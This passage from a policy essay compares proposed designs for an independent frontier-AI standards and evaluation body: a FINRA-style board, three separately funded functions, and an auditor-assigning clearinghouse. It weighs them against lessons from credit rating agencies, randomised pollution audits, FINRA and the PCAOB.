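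Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that polices American brokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works. Brokers have to belong to it and fund it. It writes binding rules and punishes brokers who break them. Its board has 12 public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

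A 12–10 public majority is thin, because industry would win 12–10 if two public governors regularly sided with it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can act against any one of them without putting much of its funding at risk. A body for frontier AI might have six or seven members, and if one of six equal contributors refused to pay, it would lose a sixth of its budget. As long as membership was voluntary, every large developer could threaten to stop paying.

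Mark Thomas, a law graduate who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would control the body's budget. This would help, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the computing power and also build models. A government supervisor, built up from the US testing centre, could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce a good one.

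Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is less reassuring, because it gives companies a veto over the people meant to restrain them. A candidate would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, so on a board like FINRA's, any five of the ten industry governors could keep out a critic. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, and a board that the companies despise would probably achieve little.

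Competition law is another obstacle. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that expects self-regulation to play a large part in American AI policy, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on self-regulation. Rivals that agree to delay their products can look much like a cartel, even if they do so out of concern for safety. Thomas suggests that Congress create an antitrust exception, or that the president use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary agreement in the meantime.

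Hassabis's plan envisages outside auditors helping with assessments and new tests, but gives rights and consumer groups no seat. Thomas would let civil-society representatives help choose the first independent governors, unless Congress named those governors in the law. The representatives would have no continuing role.

### Keeping company money away from the definition of "safe"

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accepted the FINRA idea but proposed splitting the work into three structurally and financially separate functions. One organisation would write specifications for what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and others would evaluate the models.

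AI companies could not fund the specifications. They would instead pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. This division is sensible because a company that funds a testing platform has less chance to bias the result than one that funds the definition of a pass. It is imperfect because the engineers who build a platform also decide what it can measure easily.

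For the evaluations, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing institutions such as RAND, which can handle classified research, with others such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which knows about civil and political rights. These institutions would coordinate existing evaluators in governments, non-profits and universities. RAND has awkward ties to the federal government, as does the Center to the technology companies that help fund it. Nguyen and colleagues apply their strict ban only to the specifications and are much vaguer about who would pay the evaluators.

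Their best idea is to tie funding to access. A developer would promise both money and access to its models for several years in the same agreement, including models it uses internally but hasn't released. It then couldn't quietly withdraw one while keeping up the other.

The plan also provides for secrecy from the beginning. Ratings would be unclassified, some findings would stay between the evaluator and the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. It reserves seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protects funding for assessing effects on rights such as privacy. A civil-liberties group with a reserved seat might still have nobody with a security clearance, and would then have to trust colleagues about the most dangerous results.

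### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a third design. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, criticises the fact that AI developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does. Under its proposal, the government would create a clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms, and would accredit auditors that meet minimum standards. Companies that opt in would pay fees, which would help new auditors enter the market. The clearinghouse would decide which auditor examines which company.

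Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million from each audit of a developer that releases three models a year. If the developer chooses its own auditor, a harsh report on the first model may cost the evaluator the other two audits, worth $2 million. If a clearinghouse assigns the audits, the developer can complain about the report but can't take away the next contract. The evaluator still has to please the clearinghouse, which presumably has less interest in a flattering result.

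Opt-in membership is the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad report has every reason to stay out. Buyers, insurers or the government would have to make membership valuable, for example by purchasing only from members. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, also proposes a fund between developers and assessors. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute first ran on behalf of developers and philanthropists. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, since the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took over the fund in 2025.

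Garcia and Siegel Singh don't want to leave everything to a government agency, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent of the president. Other think tanks disagree about how much to trust officials. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) could accept a self-regulatory body that uses accredited evaluators, with a public agency as a backstop. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set the standards, arguing that there are no standards at all if companies can define safety for themselves.

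### The designs compared

| | Frontier AI Standards Body (Hassabis) | Three separate functions (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) | Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Non-industry funders for specifications; companies for shared tools; unclear for evaluations | Companies that opt in |
| Who appoints | Unsettled, but independent members would hold most board seats | Unsettled, but some seats go to public-interest groups and allied governments | The clearinghouse accredits auditors and assigns them to companies |
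| Who has guaranteed access to models | Nobody at first; the body itself once testing is compulsory | Evaluators, under multi-year agreements that include unreleased models | At most the assigned auditor, in companies that opt in |
| Who may publish | No rule for the body's own findings | Evaluators may release ratings, but not confidential or classified findings | Not covered by the four recommendations |
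| Who can object with effect | The federal supervisor | Groups with reserved seats, from inside | The clearinghouse and the government, which oversee auditors |

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public-interest group to have access to the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator, but none of these designs offers all three.

Hassabis's proposed body is the furthest from tripartism. Independent scientists on the board would see test results and take part in decisions, but they would serve as individuals, and the board would include no consumer or rights group. A faithful copy of FINRA would give outsiders slightly more power, because the SEC must invite public comment on FINRA's proposed rules, and people harmed by the SEC's decision on a rule can challenge it in court. These rights would let outsiders contest a rule but not act against a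 developer that breaks one.

The plan by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest. Evaluators would get much of the information, and public-interest groups would have seats. But if the body ignored them, they could only complain, and confidentiality might limit their complaints. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, an auditor would see the evidence for its own assignment, but a rights group that wasn't an accredited auditor might see nothing.

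Congress could add a right to sue if it made testing compulsory. It could also let accredited groups ask a court to order a test that the body had wrongly skipped, a more modest power than prosecuting developers.

### How similar bodies have performed

Nguyen and colleagues describe credit rating as the closest analogy to companies paying for their own evaluations. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and bond issuers have paid for most ratings since the 1970s. Before the 2008 crash, the agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

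The agencies also relied on poor models of house prices, so payment wasn't the only cause. But a difference in timing helps to isolate the effect of payment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for most bonds until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

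In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, a remedy much like the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse. Congress reduced this to a study in the final law, and the SEC never created the board, so issuers still choose who rates them. The political obstacles to taking that choice away from companies may therefore be greater than the design problems.

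There is good evidence that assigning auditors to firms can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid at a fixed rate. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

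The researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone may have less effect. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a bioweapon. Even so, the experiment suggests having a second team repeat some of the tests, a step the AI proposals mostly leave out. That team would need the same access to the model as the first.

FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, when it had another name, it received several credible warnings about the firm of Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars, but it failed to stop him. In a 2009 review, FINRA attributed this failure partly to uncertainty about whether the investments fell within its powers. An AI body with a narrow list of dangers could similarly fail to act on a new one.

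FINRA does better on publication because it keeps a public database of brokers' disciplinary records. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used it to show that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. These figures reflect badly on the industry and arguably on FINRA too, but outsiders could calculate them only because FINRA publishes the records. Hassabis's plan has no similar provision, though adding one would cost very little.

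Critics on the right have a different objection, that self-regulatory bodies are opaque and unaccountable. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) recalls that the newspaper had earlier published this argument, but supports such a body for AI on the grounds that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. A federal appeals court shared some of the concern in 2024, when it ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that barred a model from the market would likely face the same challenge.

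The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is the closest existing equivalent of a clearinghouse. It inspected 312 recent audits by six large firms and found serious deficiencies at an average rate of 13%, down from the year before, according to CAQ (2026), the auditors' trade association. But companies still choose their auditors, and the board isn't safe from politics. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that the Trump administration gave the board new leadership in February 2026.

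Staff can also leak secrets to the firms they inspect. Employees of the board told KPMG in advance which of its audits they would examine, in one case after KPMG had hired one of their colleagues, and the SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI evaluator's employee could similarly leak secret test questions to a developer. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers so that evaluation isn't just a step towards a job at a developer. Evaluation organisations would need to pay well, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

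### What the designers stand to gain

Hassabis ran one of the companies that the standards body would test. Google can afford the fees and would help choose the industry members of the board. The plan exempts models below the frontier, so it isn't an obvious attempt to burden start-ups. But a developer of a powerful open model would have to pass tests initially written in consultation with its largest competitors.

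Elham Tabassi directs the AI programme at Brookings, and Vinh Nguyen and Kat Duffy work at the Council on Foreign Relations. They want a small coalition, including a "measurement science group" and a "neutral convener", to draft the new body's design. Either think tank could plausibly fill one of those places. In October, Nguyen argued in the Council's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation could work if companies collaborated with the government and others.

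The Center for Democracy and Technology, a possible evaluator under their plan, has published its own guide to the subject, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The guide argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but also calls reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to construct. An organisation only looking for work would probably have left out that difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't test frontier models, so it would benefit less obviously from its clearinghouse.

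People who know enough to design such a body usually work somewhere that could join it, so these interests are hard to avoid. I think it matters more whether a design lets someone else take over the job later. The clearinghouse would help new auditors enter the market and could stop sending work to bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues name RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology only as examples, but they don't explain how a rival could replace either one if it became too friendly with the developers.
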